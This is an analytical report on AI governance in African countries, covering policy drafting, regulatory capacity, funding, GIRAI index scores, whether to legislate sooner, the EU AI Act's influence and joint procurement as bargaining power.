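South Africa has not got past drafting an AI policy. After the government withdrew its draft in April 2026 over invented references, it gave no date for a new version, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In August, McLeod (2026) noted in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* that a World Bank report did not list the country among economies with a national AI strategy. South Africa mainly needs people who can write and check a policy. Money for an AI regulator would not help yet, because no adopted text defines what the regulator would do. Finishing the policy will not in itself produce binding rules. The law firm DLA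 Piper (2026) points out that the government still has to develop the regulatory framework, and advises it to use existing law where possible.

Kenya's AI bill stalled at the adoption stage, with the responsible Senate committee opposed to it. The bill's supporters can offer lighter penalties or wait for the national policy that the committee wants first. Hiring auditors would not help the bill pass, but it would help with Kenya's data protection act, which reached the enforcement stage years ago. An assessor should therefore record a stage for each law or policy rather than one for the whole country.

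Zimbabwe got further with its strategy. In October 2025 Shehu and Onunwa listed it among the countries still drafting one. The president has since launched the strategy, but the bodies it plans were not yet operating in May 2026. Before placing Zimbabwe at the fourth stage, an assessor should check whether it completed the funding stage. If the 2027 budget allocates nothing to the new bodies, the obstacle is money, and a newly appointed director would have no staff.

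In the Lawyers Hub's 2026 index, every sub-region of the continent also scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. The organisation concludes that the next phase "is about budgets and staff, not more documents". This advice suits the roughly 15 states that it counts as having a formal AI framework. Another 24 were still drafting one, and the remaining 15 or so of the 54 states had apparently not begun. Some countries without a framework could skip the strategy and strengthen a data protection authority instead, but others may need a document before their finance ministry will release any money.

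### Who says what is going wrong

The fullest list of causes comes from a workshop that the OECD held in Nairobi on 10 and 11 March 2026 with the French development agency and Britain's foreign ministry. Kenya's ICT ministry co-hosted it. Senior officials and experts from 12 African countries discussed their shared difficulties, then held panels on agriculture, language models and regulation.

Much of the OECD's account rests on what officials said about their own governments. Officials know things that no public document shows, such as which ministry blocks a budget request. But these officials were speaking in front of foreign funders, and it is easier to tell a funder that a ministry lacks money than that it dislikes oversight.

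Two other studies offer a partial check. Shehu and Onunwa worked mostly from policy documents, official pages and news reports. For CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), researchers in 14 countries reviewed the literature and interviewed people in government, companies, universities, the media and civil society. CIPESA works on digital rights, so it pays more attention than the OECD to governments' own misuse of AI.

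Most of the evidence that split mandates and competing needs slow governments down comes from the officials. Researchers outside the workshop also report a shortage of specialists, unstable funding and dependence on foreign systems. Only outsiders complain about secretive drafting, which is not on the OECD's list of shared challenges. It is also the cause that officials would most clearly have to blame on themselves.

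### Too few specialists

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a model that flags fraudulent welfare claims, and the seller says it is 95% accurate. If 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the model correctly classifies 95% of each group, it will flag 1,900 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones. About seven in ten flagged claims will be honest. An official who can't do this calculation may sign the contract without asking for a better model or insisting that a person check each case.

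The same shortage affects regulators. According to the OECD, most African countries have bodies with relevant mandates, such as data protection authorities and telecoms regulators, but they have little technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI. This matches what Shehu and Onunwa found. The Lawyers Hub estimates that only 3% of the world's AI talent lives in Africa, and blames limited university courses and low pay, which lead specialists to move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies.

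Such figures need some caution. The telecoms industry body GSMA says in *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways* that consolidated evidence on Africa's AI talent is limited. A continental share is also of little use for judging a particular regulator, which might need only half a dozen people who can test a model and who stay in the job. An assessor can ask the regulator how many such people it employs, how many posts are vacant and how its salaries compare with a bank's.

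Specialists would not have prevented every failure. South Africa's department needed someone to look up 67 references, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Kenya had the expertise, at least for a while. Before the health insurer's income model went live, consultants found that it was unfair, but nobody with the power to stop the government's launch acted on the finding.

### Money that can disappear

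Shehu and Onunwa found that only a few governments had dedicated multi-year AI budgets. Most relied on donors or on general ICT budgets, which are easy to divert. If a fibre-optic project costs more than planned, a ministry can cover the difference with money meant for AI without reporting a cut to parliament.

Donor money causes a different problem, because a grant can pay for consultants, workshops and a printed strategy, then end just as the government needs to pay inspectors' salaries. The OECD reports that AI projects often lack stable funding for monitoring and maintenance after the pilot, and that development aid is declining. In Zambia, for example, the US aid agency USAID helped write the 2024–2026 AI strategy, but the US government closed the agency in July 2025, halfway through the strategy's term. USAID therefore can't fund the next steps, though there is no evidence that it had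 promised to.

Shehu and Onunwa found that in countries still drafting in 2025, such as Namibia and Botswana, progress often depended on donor partnerships or university-led consultations. This left the timetable uncertain because others decided when the governments' work would continue.

A small but specific budget can be more useful than a large promise. Mauritius set aside 25 million rupees (roughly $550,000) in its 2025–2026 budget for a public sector AI programme, and anyone can check next year whether the ministry spent it. Kenya's promise of KSh 152 billion is about 2,000 times as large, but much harder to check.

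An assessor should also look at how a country spends its AI budget. Ethiopia gives its AI institute a generous budget, but much of the institute's work is building AI products. Spending the same amount on inspecting AI products would do more to protect people.

### Split mandates and competing needs

AI affects the work of nearly every ministry. The OECD reports that governments have spread responsibility for governing it across several ministries, and that coordination is at an early stage. This slows progress because a health ministry may wait for the ICT ministry to write rules on diagnostic software while the ICT ministry assumes that the health ministry is responsible for hospitals, so neither asks for a budget. Shehu and Onunwa describe discussions in Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe as fragmented across ministries, which gives the officials' account some support for those three countries.

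A country can reasonably spread AI governance across several bodies, and the OECD recommends that existing regulators keep their mandates, but delay is likely when nobody has decided who does what. An assessor can pick one system, such as a model that reads X-rays in public hospitals, and ask each ministry who must approve it and who can switch it off. If two ministries claim the same role, or none does, unclear mandates are part of what is holding the country back.

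Competing needs are a more defensible reason for slow progress. A minister who must choose between an AI regulator and electricity for a rural clinic will choose the clinic, and most voters would agree. Participants in Nairobi named limited connectivity and computing power among their most frequent difficulties, and the OECD notes that data centres also need reliable energy and water. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data centre capacity, according to the Lawyers Hub.

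But this explains slow progress in building AI much better than slow progress in governing it. A regulator needs salaries, laptops and a car for inspections, but it doesn't need its own data centre. If Kenya spent 1% of its planned KSh 152 billion on oversight, the regulator would have about $11 million, or roughly $2 million a year until 2030.

AI can affect people even where infrastructure is poor. Togo's model used mobile phone records to score farmers in some of the country's poorest areas. A government that waits for full electrification before writing any AI rules will leave people like them unprotected in the meantime.

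### Systems built and run abroad

Many AI systems used in African countries come from companies based elsewhere. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* summarises a 2025 meeting on internet governance where the leadership of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, said that more than 1,000 African start-ups relied on foreign AI models. According to the Lawyers Hub, African countries also depend on foreign companies for cloud computing, advanced chips and undersea cables.

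Suppose a regulator in Accra orders a local lender to explain how its model scores applicants. The lender rents the model from a company in California and has never seen the training data. It can forward the request, but the company may refuse, and Ghana's market is small enough that the company could leave rather than comply. The OECD describes governments' options as limited. They include taxing foreign companies' local revenue and setting conditions for access to the market.

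The regulator can still learn a lot from the results. It could order the lender to run 1,000 test applications through the model, half with women's names and half with men's but otherwise identical, and compare the refusals. The regulator would need a local company it can compel and someone who knows how to design the test, but it wouldn't need the foreign company's cooperation.

Independent researchers can make this kind of testing cheaper. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers that began in 2018, has developed open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages, according to the OECD. A regulator could use them to check whether a foreign chatbot that gives health advice works as well in Hausa as in English, and stop a clinic from using the chatbot if it does not.

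Some governments are building their own models. Egypt has deployed Karnak, an Arabic model, in public administration, and Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. These projects may reduce dependence on foreign companies and serve local languages better, but they still need oversight because a government can be as secretive about its own system as a foreign company. Kenya's health insurer, for example, was secretive about its system.

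Small countries might also negotiate with foreign companies as a group. The Lawyers Hub argues that most African countries are too small to control their own computing, data and rules, and that sub-regions are the smallest units that could. Its example is the West African bloc ECOWAS, which it says has the continent's only binding regional data framework. A company willing to leave Ghana might be less willing to leave all of ECOWAS, but only if the bloc's members enforced the same rules.

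### Drafting out of public view

Shehu and Onunwa complain that too many strategies are unpublished or hard to find, that governments rarely update them and that nobody documents the consultations. Secrecy can slow a policy down because mistakes are found late, when they are harder to correct. Companies or campaigners who first see a text in parliament are also more likely to oppose it, because they had no earlier chance to change it.

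Consultation may be even rarer than Shehu and Onunwa's assessments suggest. They call Kenya's consultations broad, but two of their examples are a meeting of more than 200 educators in June 2025 and a workshop at Mount Kenya University in July about the university's own AI strategy. The government had launched the national strategy in March, so neither event can have influenced it. Ethiopia adopted its AI policy in June 2024, but the two workshops they list as evidence of participation took place in July 2024 and July 2025. A better test is whether people could comment on a draft before the government adopted it, and whether the government published its response to the comments.

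South Africa complicates the argument. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, describes the withdrawn draft as the product of several years of work, with public submissions and extensive consultation. Experts from the Center helped shape the draft, so Adams is not a neutral judge, but nobody seems to dispute that the government consulted widely. The consultations still did not catch the draft's invented references, which outsiders found only after publication.

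Publishing a strategy lets outsiders check its details, while consultation gathers opinions on it. South Africa's openness made its failure more visible than it would have been elsewhere. A government that adopted a strategy with the same invented references but didn't publish it would look more successful in any count of strategies.

CIPESA warns that African governments could use AI as a tool of control, which suggests a less innocent reason for secrecy. It recommends that they publish what AI they buy, what it is for and how it affects people. A ministry that uses facial recognition cameras to watch protesters has an obvious reason not to publish this. Giving such a ministry more training and money could make matters worse.

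### Whether governments prefer training to restraint

In the 2026 edition of GIRAI, the human-rights-based index, the Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation for 65.52% of African frameworks on labour and skills. This was the only area in which the African figure was above the global average. The Center found such evidence for only 20.45% of African frameworks on ethics and sustainability, although these topics had the widest policy coverage.

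These percentages match 19 out of 29 frameworks and 9 out of 44. The Center may have counted differently, but no other plausible fractions fit so well with the 170 African cases it found in total. If these counts are right, a few doubtful judgements would not explain the gap. Even if the researchers had wrongly credited five frameworks on labour and skills and wrongly failed five on ethics and sustainability, the corrected rates would still be 48% and 32%.

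A lack of capacity could explain part of the gap. A government can run a coding course with ordinary teachers, but an audit for bias needs specialists it may not have. Evidence of training is also easier to find. Egypt announced in July 2025 that 1,300 AI trainees had graduated, while a regulator that quietly persuades a bank to fix its model may leave no public record.

The worldwide figures suggest that preferences matter too. Of the 135 countries that GIRAI covers, 72 have frameworks on retraining workers, but only 39 have frameworks that protect workers from AI-related harm. The 135 include rich countries, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Similarly, the researchers found some activity on AI literacy in 106 countries, but evidence in only 27 that governments were carrying out frameworks on children's rights in AI.

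Disclosure is an even better test because it requires so little. A government needs only a web page and an instruction to its ministries to list the AI systems it uses. Only 18% of the countries require such disclosure, the lowest result for any indicator, while 58% have some kind of framework on transparency and explainability. Many governments apparently accept transparency as a principle but don't want to apply it to themselves. Some may not know which systems their ministries use, which is also a reason to start a list.

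Politicians have good reasons to prefer training to regulation. A minister who hands out certificates at a graduation ceremony can get good press the next day, but a strong regulator may find a fault in the ministry's own system and bring the minister bad press. Training also makes few enemies, while a binding duty gives every company that must comply a reason to complain.

There is less evidence that funders share this preference. Google's charitable arm is training 3,000 young Kenyans, and a technology company has more to gain from new users than from new inspectors. The OECD's selection of national initiatives lists training programmes in eight countries but AI governance frameworks in only two, Egypt and Rwanda. The selection is incomplete, though, and records data protection laws separately. Public funders have also paid for work on oversight. Canada's International Development Research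 Centre and the British government helped to fund GIRAI, and a fund set up by Britain and Kenya supports safe and inclusive AI. To settle the question, a researcher would have to add up what the main funders spend on training and on oversight.

### Whether richer countries score higher

According to Le360, GIRAI attributes the differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than political ambition. If that is right, richer countries should usually do better, because they can afford more officials and better equipment. As a quick test, the table compares four African countries, using rounded 2024 figures for GDP per person as the measure of income.

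| Country | GDP per person | GIRAI score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | About $6,300 | 29.68 (press reports) |
| Kenya | About $2,200 | 39.53 |
| Benin | About $1,500 | 37.01 |
| Nigeria | About $1,000 | 45.93 |

South Africa's score of just under 30 needs checking against the country-level data on the index's own site before anyone relies on it. The score appears in allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026), which ranks the country 77th in the world but repeats the mistaken claim that it came second in Africa. The score is plausible for 77th place, since Senegal, in 74th, scored about 31 or more.

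If the score is correct, the richest of the four countries scored lowest and the poorest scored highest. South Africa's economy is also nearly 20 times the size of Benin's, so it could afford a far larger regulator. The invented references can't explain South Africa's low score, because GIRAI's evidence period ended in September 2025, more than six months before the government published the draft.

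This is still very weak evidence about countries in general. If income and scores were unrelated, a random ordering of four countries would run at least this strongly against the expected pattern about one time in six. The countries are also not a random sample, since three of them are in the African top five. Nigeria's income ranking depends partly on its currency. In 2022, before the naira lost most of its value, Nigeria's income per person in dollars was about the same as Kenya's. The fall in the exchange rate lowered that figure without making Nigeria's officials less capable.

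The lower scores reported by allAfrica also suggest that scores don't closely follow income. Zambia scored 29.12, almost level with South Africa, although its income per person is about a fifth of South Africa's. Mauritius is considerably richer than South Africa but scored 26.29. These scores make it harder to dismiss the result as the effect of one unusual country, but six countries is still a small sample.

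This comparison is enough to disprove the claim that a country's income decides its score, but it is too small to show that income has no effect. Across all 135 countries, the average score is 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, so money and the institutions that usually come with it probably matter a great deal, even though they don't explain how these African countries rank.

The comparison also can't show that Nigeria's government is more ambitious than South Africa's, because income is only a rough measure of capacity. A rich country can have an understaffed ICT department, and a poor one can have a few excellent officials who stay for ten years. The index's change of method also affects the result. Afadhali (2024) reported in *South Africa Tops Africa On Responsible AI Use Index* that the first edition of GIRAI ranked South Africa first in Africa and 42nd in the world,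 and the country did not lose most of its capacity or ambition in two years.

A fairer test would use all 39 African countries in the index and replace income with a closer measure of capacity, such as the number of technical staff at each country's data protection authority. It would compare this number with the share of frameworks each country had implemented, separating expensive measures from cheap ones. Lack of capacity would be a convincing explanation if countries with few specialists published lists of the systems they use but did not audit algorithms, though not if well-staffed governments also failed to publish such lists.

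## Whether African countries should legislate sooner

A country can lack an AI law because its government has decided to wait. South Africa was still a "no" on the AI-law question when it published its draft AI policy in April 2026. The communications department was offering principles and guidelines "rather than binding rules at this stage", as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) put it, and planned to base later legislation on them. According to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026), the final policy was expected by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, with sector strategies and supporting regulation to follow from 2027/28.

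By December 2026 the answer was still no, but it needed more explanation. The department withdrew the draft policy because it contained invented references. This set the policy back by about a year, so part of the delay is now accidental. In Kenya, a Senate committee, not the government, wants the AI bill to wait for a national policy.

An assessor can distinguish a decision to wait from inaction by looking for a published document that gives a reason for waiting and a date or event that will end the wait. The entry might then read "no, by decision, until 2027/28". Either way, anyone an AI system harms in the meantime can rely only on existing laws. Much of the disagreement about waiting is about how much those laws can help them.

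### The case for binding rules now

In 2022, ALT Advisory doubted that strategies would do enough for human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes GIRAI, went further in July 2026, when its head, Rachel Adams, called for enforceable obligations, independent oversight, public disclosure and accessible ways to get redress.

The argument for legislating sooner is that nobody can sue a government for failing to follow its AI strategy, and that data protection law has the gaps described earlier and helps only some of the people AI systems affect.

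GIRAI's figures support the first half of this. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks the researchers found were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and results were weakest for AI in public services. A government's own voluntary principles are unlikely to stop it from misusing AI.

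The figures are less useful for judging whether a new law would work. Only 45% of active frameworks in the Global South showed any evidence of implementation, and the Center's summary does not give separate rates for binding and non-binding frameworks. A much higher rate for binding frameworks would be a strong reason to legislate soon, but if the rates are similar, passing a law may change little.

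Neither organisation's position requires a single, comprehensive AI act, because an amendment to a data protection or procurement law could also create an enforceable duty. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center preferred flexible policy frameworks to detailed, prescriptive rules, though it was writing about the UN's dialogue on AI, not national law.

### Harmful uses in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda

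The Center also points to documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. The phrase echoes the EU's AI Act, which uses it for practices it bans, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Center's announcement does not identify the systems, their users or their effects on people, so the cases are weak evidence until someone checks them in the index's country-level data.

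Other sources describe uses in Uganda and Kenya that might qualify, although none links them to GIRAI. The OECD's *Government of Uganda-Huawei Facial Recognition System* (2025) describes a partnership with the Chinese company Huawei to identify and log people as they walk through public places. Ugandan police said the system was for fighting crime. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* reports fears about surveillance of human rights defenders ahead of the 2026 elections, and notes that Ugandans must also register their SIM cards with biometric data linked to the national ID. These are reasons to worry, but they are not documented cases of misuse.

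CIPESA's *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report* found that people in Kenya had used deepfakes and automated campaigns to discredit opponents during elections and protests. The EU requires labels on deepfakes instead of banning them, so this example may not be what the Center had in mind. Kenya and Uganda also have Chinese-built surveillance of public spaces, according to CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa Privacy Rights and Regulatory Gaps*. The study that CMS summarises covers 11 countries but not Ghana, and none of these sources describes a Ghanaian case.

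The same study does show why it matters who uses the technology. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with one of the study's editors, reports that the 11 governments spent over $2 billion on these systems, with no independent evidence that they work, and used them to monitor activists and track protesters. Nigeria spent the most, $470 million, and Mauritius spent $456 million, together almost half the total. Nigeria also ranks first in Africa in GIRAI, and Mauritius came closest to having an AI law in 2022.

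A new law would protect protesters only if it bound the police and gave someone outside the government the power to stop them. CIPESA's *Kenya Doesn’t Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* warns that AI laws will not protect citizens where institutional checks are weak, and that the state may use AI to extend its reach. This is an objection to badly designed laws more than to early ones. Kenya's AI bill, for example, would let the president remove the AI commissioner on a minister's recommendation, even though the commissioner may have to confront the government.

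### Strengthening the laws countries already have

The OECD advises governments to check which provisions of their data protection, consumer protection and sector laws already apply to AI before they draft a new law. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities and gradually learn to examine AI systems. They could also run sandboxes, in which companies test a system under supervision before its full release. Senegal is considering a sandbox for start-ups.

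The OECD considers it more feasible for existing regulators to oversee AI than to create a new AI regulator, but it does not estimate what either would cost. Using existing regulators would cost less because they already have staff and legal powers. A central bank, for example, can check credit models by adding two specialists to a department that already inspects banks, while a new AI regulator would need those two specialists as well as a director, an office and a law.

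Law firms and lawyers' groups give similar advice. DLA Piper wants South Africa to avoid duplicate sources of regulation. Kenya's proposals could create such duplication. Its data protection authority's draft guidance requires organisations to register before they deploy AI that processes personal data, and the AI bill would add a separate register of high-risk systems, so a lender could have to register the same model twice. The central message of a 2026 training session for African lawyers in Cairo was that they should take part in AI governance without waiting for comprehensive AI laws. One recommended step was to test existing law in court.

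In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled against Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, and it needed only the 2019 Data Protection Act to do so. According to *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI and Emerging Technologies*, the judgment found that the project had already processed the iris data of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment. But a study by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska, which Yilma and Wodajo summarise, highlights how hard it was for institutions to enforce the law against Worldcoin, particularly on processing and deleting data.

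Critics usually reply to the OECD that existing regulators lack both skills and powers. The OECD accepts that these regulators have limited ability to assess AI risks. In Uganda, APC's *Uneven Enforcement of Data Protection Laws Puts Data Subjects’ Rights at Risk* (2026) found inconsistent enforcement around the 2026 elections, a time when a regulator's independence is especially important.

A lack of powers is a much better reason for a new AI law than a lack of skills, because only a legal change can supply powers. A new regulator would not solve a skills shortage, since it would have to hire from the same small group of specialists and would probably take some from existing regulators. CIPESA's comments on Kenya's draft guidance show where powers are missing. The draft restricts real-time biometric surveillance but not later analysis of stored images, so the police could film a protest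 and identify the marchers afterwards. It omits electoral uses from its list of high-risk AI, less than a year before the 2027 general election. CIPESA also warns against leaving security agencies without meaningful oversight.

CIPESA was commenting on a draft, probably the guidance that the Kenyan authority published in July or a later version of it. The final text may close some of these gaps. But guidance cannot create a new power, so the authority could not use it to ban something that the 2019 act allows.

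Data protection law may itself need changes before it can be used to regulate AI. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* supports using it this way but recommends that governments extend it to cover the quality of data and the working conditions of the people who label it. Adapting existing law to that extent means passing new legislation under an old title, which differs fairly little from what supporters of early law propose.

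Money is a constraint, but governments also choose how to spend it. iAfrica reports that the Lawyers Hub and the French development agency have proposed a five-year, $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa. Split equally among 54 countries, it would give each about $740,000 a year, enough for a small team of specialists. The 11 governments in the surveillance study spent, on monitoring public places, ten times the fund's total.

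### The case against copying the EU

Kinfe Yilma, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, and Grace Mutung'u, a researcher at Strathmore University in Nairobi, published an argument in June 2026 that people could easily mistake for a case against AI laws. Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026) carries the full text. In steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems can threaten individual rights, social cohesion and national security, so African countries do need AI legislation.
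2. Many of their existing technology laws are unenforced, because governments have not set up the oversight bodies or have not given them enough resources.
3. An AI law passed in these conditions is likely to go unenforced too.
4. The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills follow the EU's risk-based approach, which bans some systems and sets requirements for others.
5. EU rules assume mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries have weak institutions, informal flows of data and people who can't easily use the rights they have.
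6. Governments should therefore first study how companies and public bodies use AI in their countries, who controls the data and who bears the harm, and base their laws on the answers.

Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that until governments have done so, they should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as health care.

The second step has plenty of support. Togo, for example, passed its data protection law in 2019 but launched the authority to enforce it only in 2025. Yet this case weakens the link between poor enforcement and European origins, which Yilma and Mutung'u introduce with a "perhaps". Togo had no authority to enforce its law, and a law written entirely from local experience would have had the same problem. And Kenyan courts have enforced a data protection act that draws heavily on European law.

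The fifth step is strongest for rules that rely on individuals to use them. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know that a machine made it. The step is weaker against risk tiers themselves, because sorting systems by how much harm they can do lets a small regulator ignore most of them. The OECD recommends risk-based rules for this reason, even though it does not consider an AI act urgent. African governments can less easily copy the apparatus around the EU's tiers, such as technical standards and bodies qualified to certify products.

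Kenya's bill copies too little in one respect, because it doesn't name any of the practices it would ban. A short list of bans based on local harms would meet Yilma and Mutung'u's demand for local relevance and be easier to enforce.

Where the government is the buyer, a moratorium would be quicker than a law, since a health minister could stop new purchases by instructing hospitals. It could also do harm. Yilma and Mutung'u mention that Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. If a model found 80 of every 100 tuberculosis cases in a district with no radiologist, where health workers would otherwise find 50, stopping it would leave 30 more of every 100 patients untreated. A pause limited to systems that nobody has tested on local patients would avoid much of this harm and still push suppliers to do the testing.

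Businesses make a related argument. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*, reported in October that the telecoms group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans had published a policy paper asking for rules based on the continent's economic circumstances. Vodacom had made a similar case in 2024 in *Why Africa needs to take its own approach to responsible AI*, which welcomed the African Union's AI strategy and said that AI's benefits depended on regulation that supports ethical use.

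Vodacom has a direct commercial interest in phasing rules in, because this would delay its costs. It uses customers' data in several African countries and is a major shareholder in Safaricom, which faces a petition in Kenya over automated decisions about customers. That does not make the proposal wrong, and the EU is also phasing in its AI Act. The proposal should be judged on whether each phase has a date and whether the early phases include duties that matter to customers, such as telling them when an automated system has cut their credit limit.

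### What the EU's Act would cost an African company

People who oppose European-style rules often cite their cost. iAfrica reports that the Lawyers Hub and the French development agency estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act costs the provider of a high-risk system €193,000 to €330,000 initially, and more than €400,000 once annual maintenance is included.

The range appears to come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated what a company would pay to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) from scratch. The study put yearly maintenance at about €71,000, and adding this to €330,000 gives just over €400,000. If this is the source, the figure is a cost per company rather than per AI system, and a company that already has such procedures, as many medical device makers do, would pay much less. The study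 also predates the final Act by three years.

Most African companies would not pay it, because the Act applies to companies outside the EU only if they supply AI systems in the EU or if someone uses the systems' results there.

| Company | Would the EU's high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A Nairobi firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to an employer in Berlin | Yes |
| A Kampala firm that ranks applicants in Uganda for an employer in Paris | Yes, because the employer uses the results in the EU |
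| An Accra start-up that sells a restaurant chatbot in France | No, only lighter duties such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine |
| A Lagos lender that scores Nigerian applicants for loans in Nigeria | No |

Even the Nairobi and Kampala firms have time to prepare, because the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The estimate is more relevant as a warning to legislators. If an African parliament copied the EU's requirement for a quality management system, the Lagos lender would have to set one up too. A large bank could afford this, but a start-up with yearly revenue of €200,000 could not. The risk assessments and record keeping that Kenya's bill requires would probably cost less, so the EU figure is not a reliable estimate for them.

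### Who influences African rules from outside

African countries have little say in the international standards that their companies may have to follow. iAfrica reports that these countries are largely absent from the OECD's AI bodies, and that European and North American experts dominate the AI committees of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. The OECD's AI principles are a recommendation, although iAfrica calls the organisation's standards binding. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. If a required standard for testing speech recognition covered only English and French, a supplier could certify a hospital system that fails in Hausa.

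European influence on the content of African rules is well documented. The African Union's strategy lists the EU's AI Act among the practices that African countries should consider, and Ethiopia's draft law, like the Kenyan bill, uses the EU's risk-based approach. Yilma and Wodajo also report that officials and drafters of the Union's strategy took part in a dialogue with the OECD in March 2024, four months before the strategy was adopted. One stated benefit was sharing information that could inform the strategy. The meeting shows that the two sides were in contact, but only comparing drafts from before and after it could show what it changed.

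Foreign organisations have also helped to write national strategies. Several contributed to Zambia's, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Ghana National AI Strategy* credits The Future Society, an international non-profit, in connection with Ghana's.

It is easier to document funding than its effects. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) lists Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation as partners, alongside the Center's Canadian and British government funders. The project with Google included training for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud services and handles Africans' personal data, so it was helping to train bodies that may one day investigate it. The training may have been excellent and neutral, but a careful authority would publish the course materials so that others could judge.

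The evidence that the United States and China have shaped African AI rules is much weaker. iAfrica cites a July 2025 US executive order promoting exports of American AI technology, which shows an aim but no effect on any African law. iAfrica also describes China's approach as building infrastructure through companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. A Ghanaian budget document quoted by GhanaFact mentions new agreements with China on AI cooperation and a $30 million grant for digital infrastructure, but no conditions about regulation. A government that depends on one supplier for its cameras and data centres may hesitate to regulate that supplier strictly, but this is conjecture without evidence such as a contract term, a loan condition or a change to draft rules.

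European pressure is partly conjecture too. Chatham House describes an expectation, at least in Europe, that Africa and the rest of the world will embrace the standards in the EU's Act, but this is not a demand. There are also simpler reasons to copy, since a ministry with few lawyers and a deadline will start from an existing text. Jake Effoduh, a contributor to the collection that Yilma and Wodajo edited, calls this kind of borrowing "normative mimicry" and sees it as part of a wider dependence on foreign institutions.

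### Rules without bargaining power

Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, disputes that African governments are late to regulate AI. Sidney argues that many already do so through data protection, cybersecurity and procurement law, and that several have clearer rules on automated decisions than the United States. In Sidney's view, they lack the power to make companies comply, which comes from having a large market, buying in large quantities, controlling data and infrastructure, and being able to audit and punish companies.

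The claim that Africa is "often ahead" is overstated. African countries have the lowest average GIRAI score of any region. Sidney's examples of ambitious early adopters include Malawi, but Data Protection Africa lists Malawi as having no right over automated decisions, although that entry may be out of date. It is also easy to be ahead of the United States, because it has no general federal data protection law.

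Sidney is more convincing about bargaining power, which African countries could gain sooner by buying AI on shared terms than by each passing an AI act. Suppose Malawi passed an excellent AI act next year and a foreign company refused to let its regulator examine a model. The company could leave Malawi and lose little business. If Malawi and five other African countries instead put the same audit clause in every public contract for AI, the company would lose six governments' business by refusing. The governments could agree on the clause without waiting for their parliaments to pass AI acts, and they could sue under ordinary contract law if a company breached it. Sidney recommends shared procurement requirements like this, along with common minimum rules on data and automated decisions.

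Contracts cannot protect people from a government that wants the harmful system. A legislature could address this with a short law, passed well before a comprehensive one. The law could require public bodies to publish a list of the AI systems they use and to have an independent body assess the risky ones before launch. It could also ban a few named practices, for the police as well as for companies. This would cost start-ups almost nothing, which would answer one of the Kenyan committee's complaints, and a regulator could check the published list without knowing any machine learning.

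The roughly ten African Union members without a data protection law would probably do better to pass one before an AI law. For the others, the main obstacle to a short AI law would be political, because it would impose duties on the government itself. South Africa could show that it has good reasons for waiting by telling its departments to publish their lists now, before it finishes its policy.
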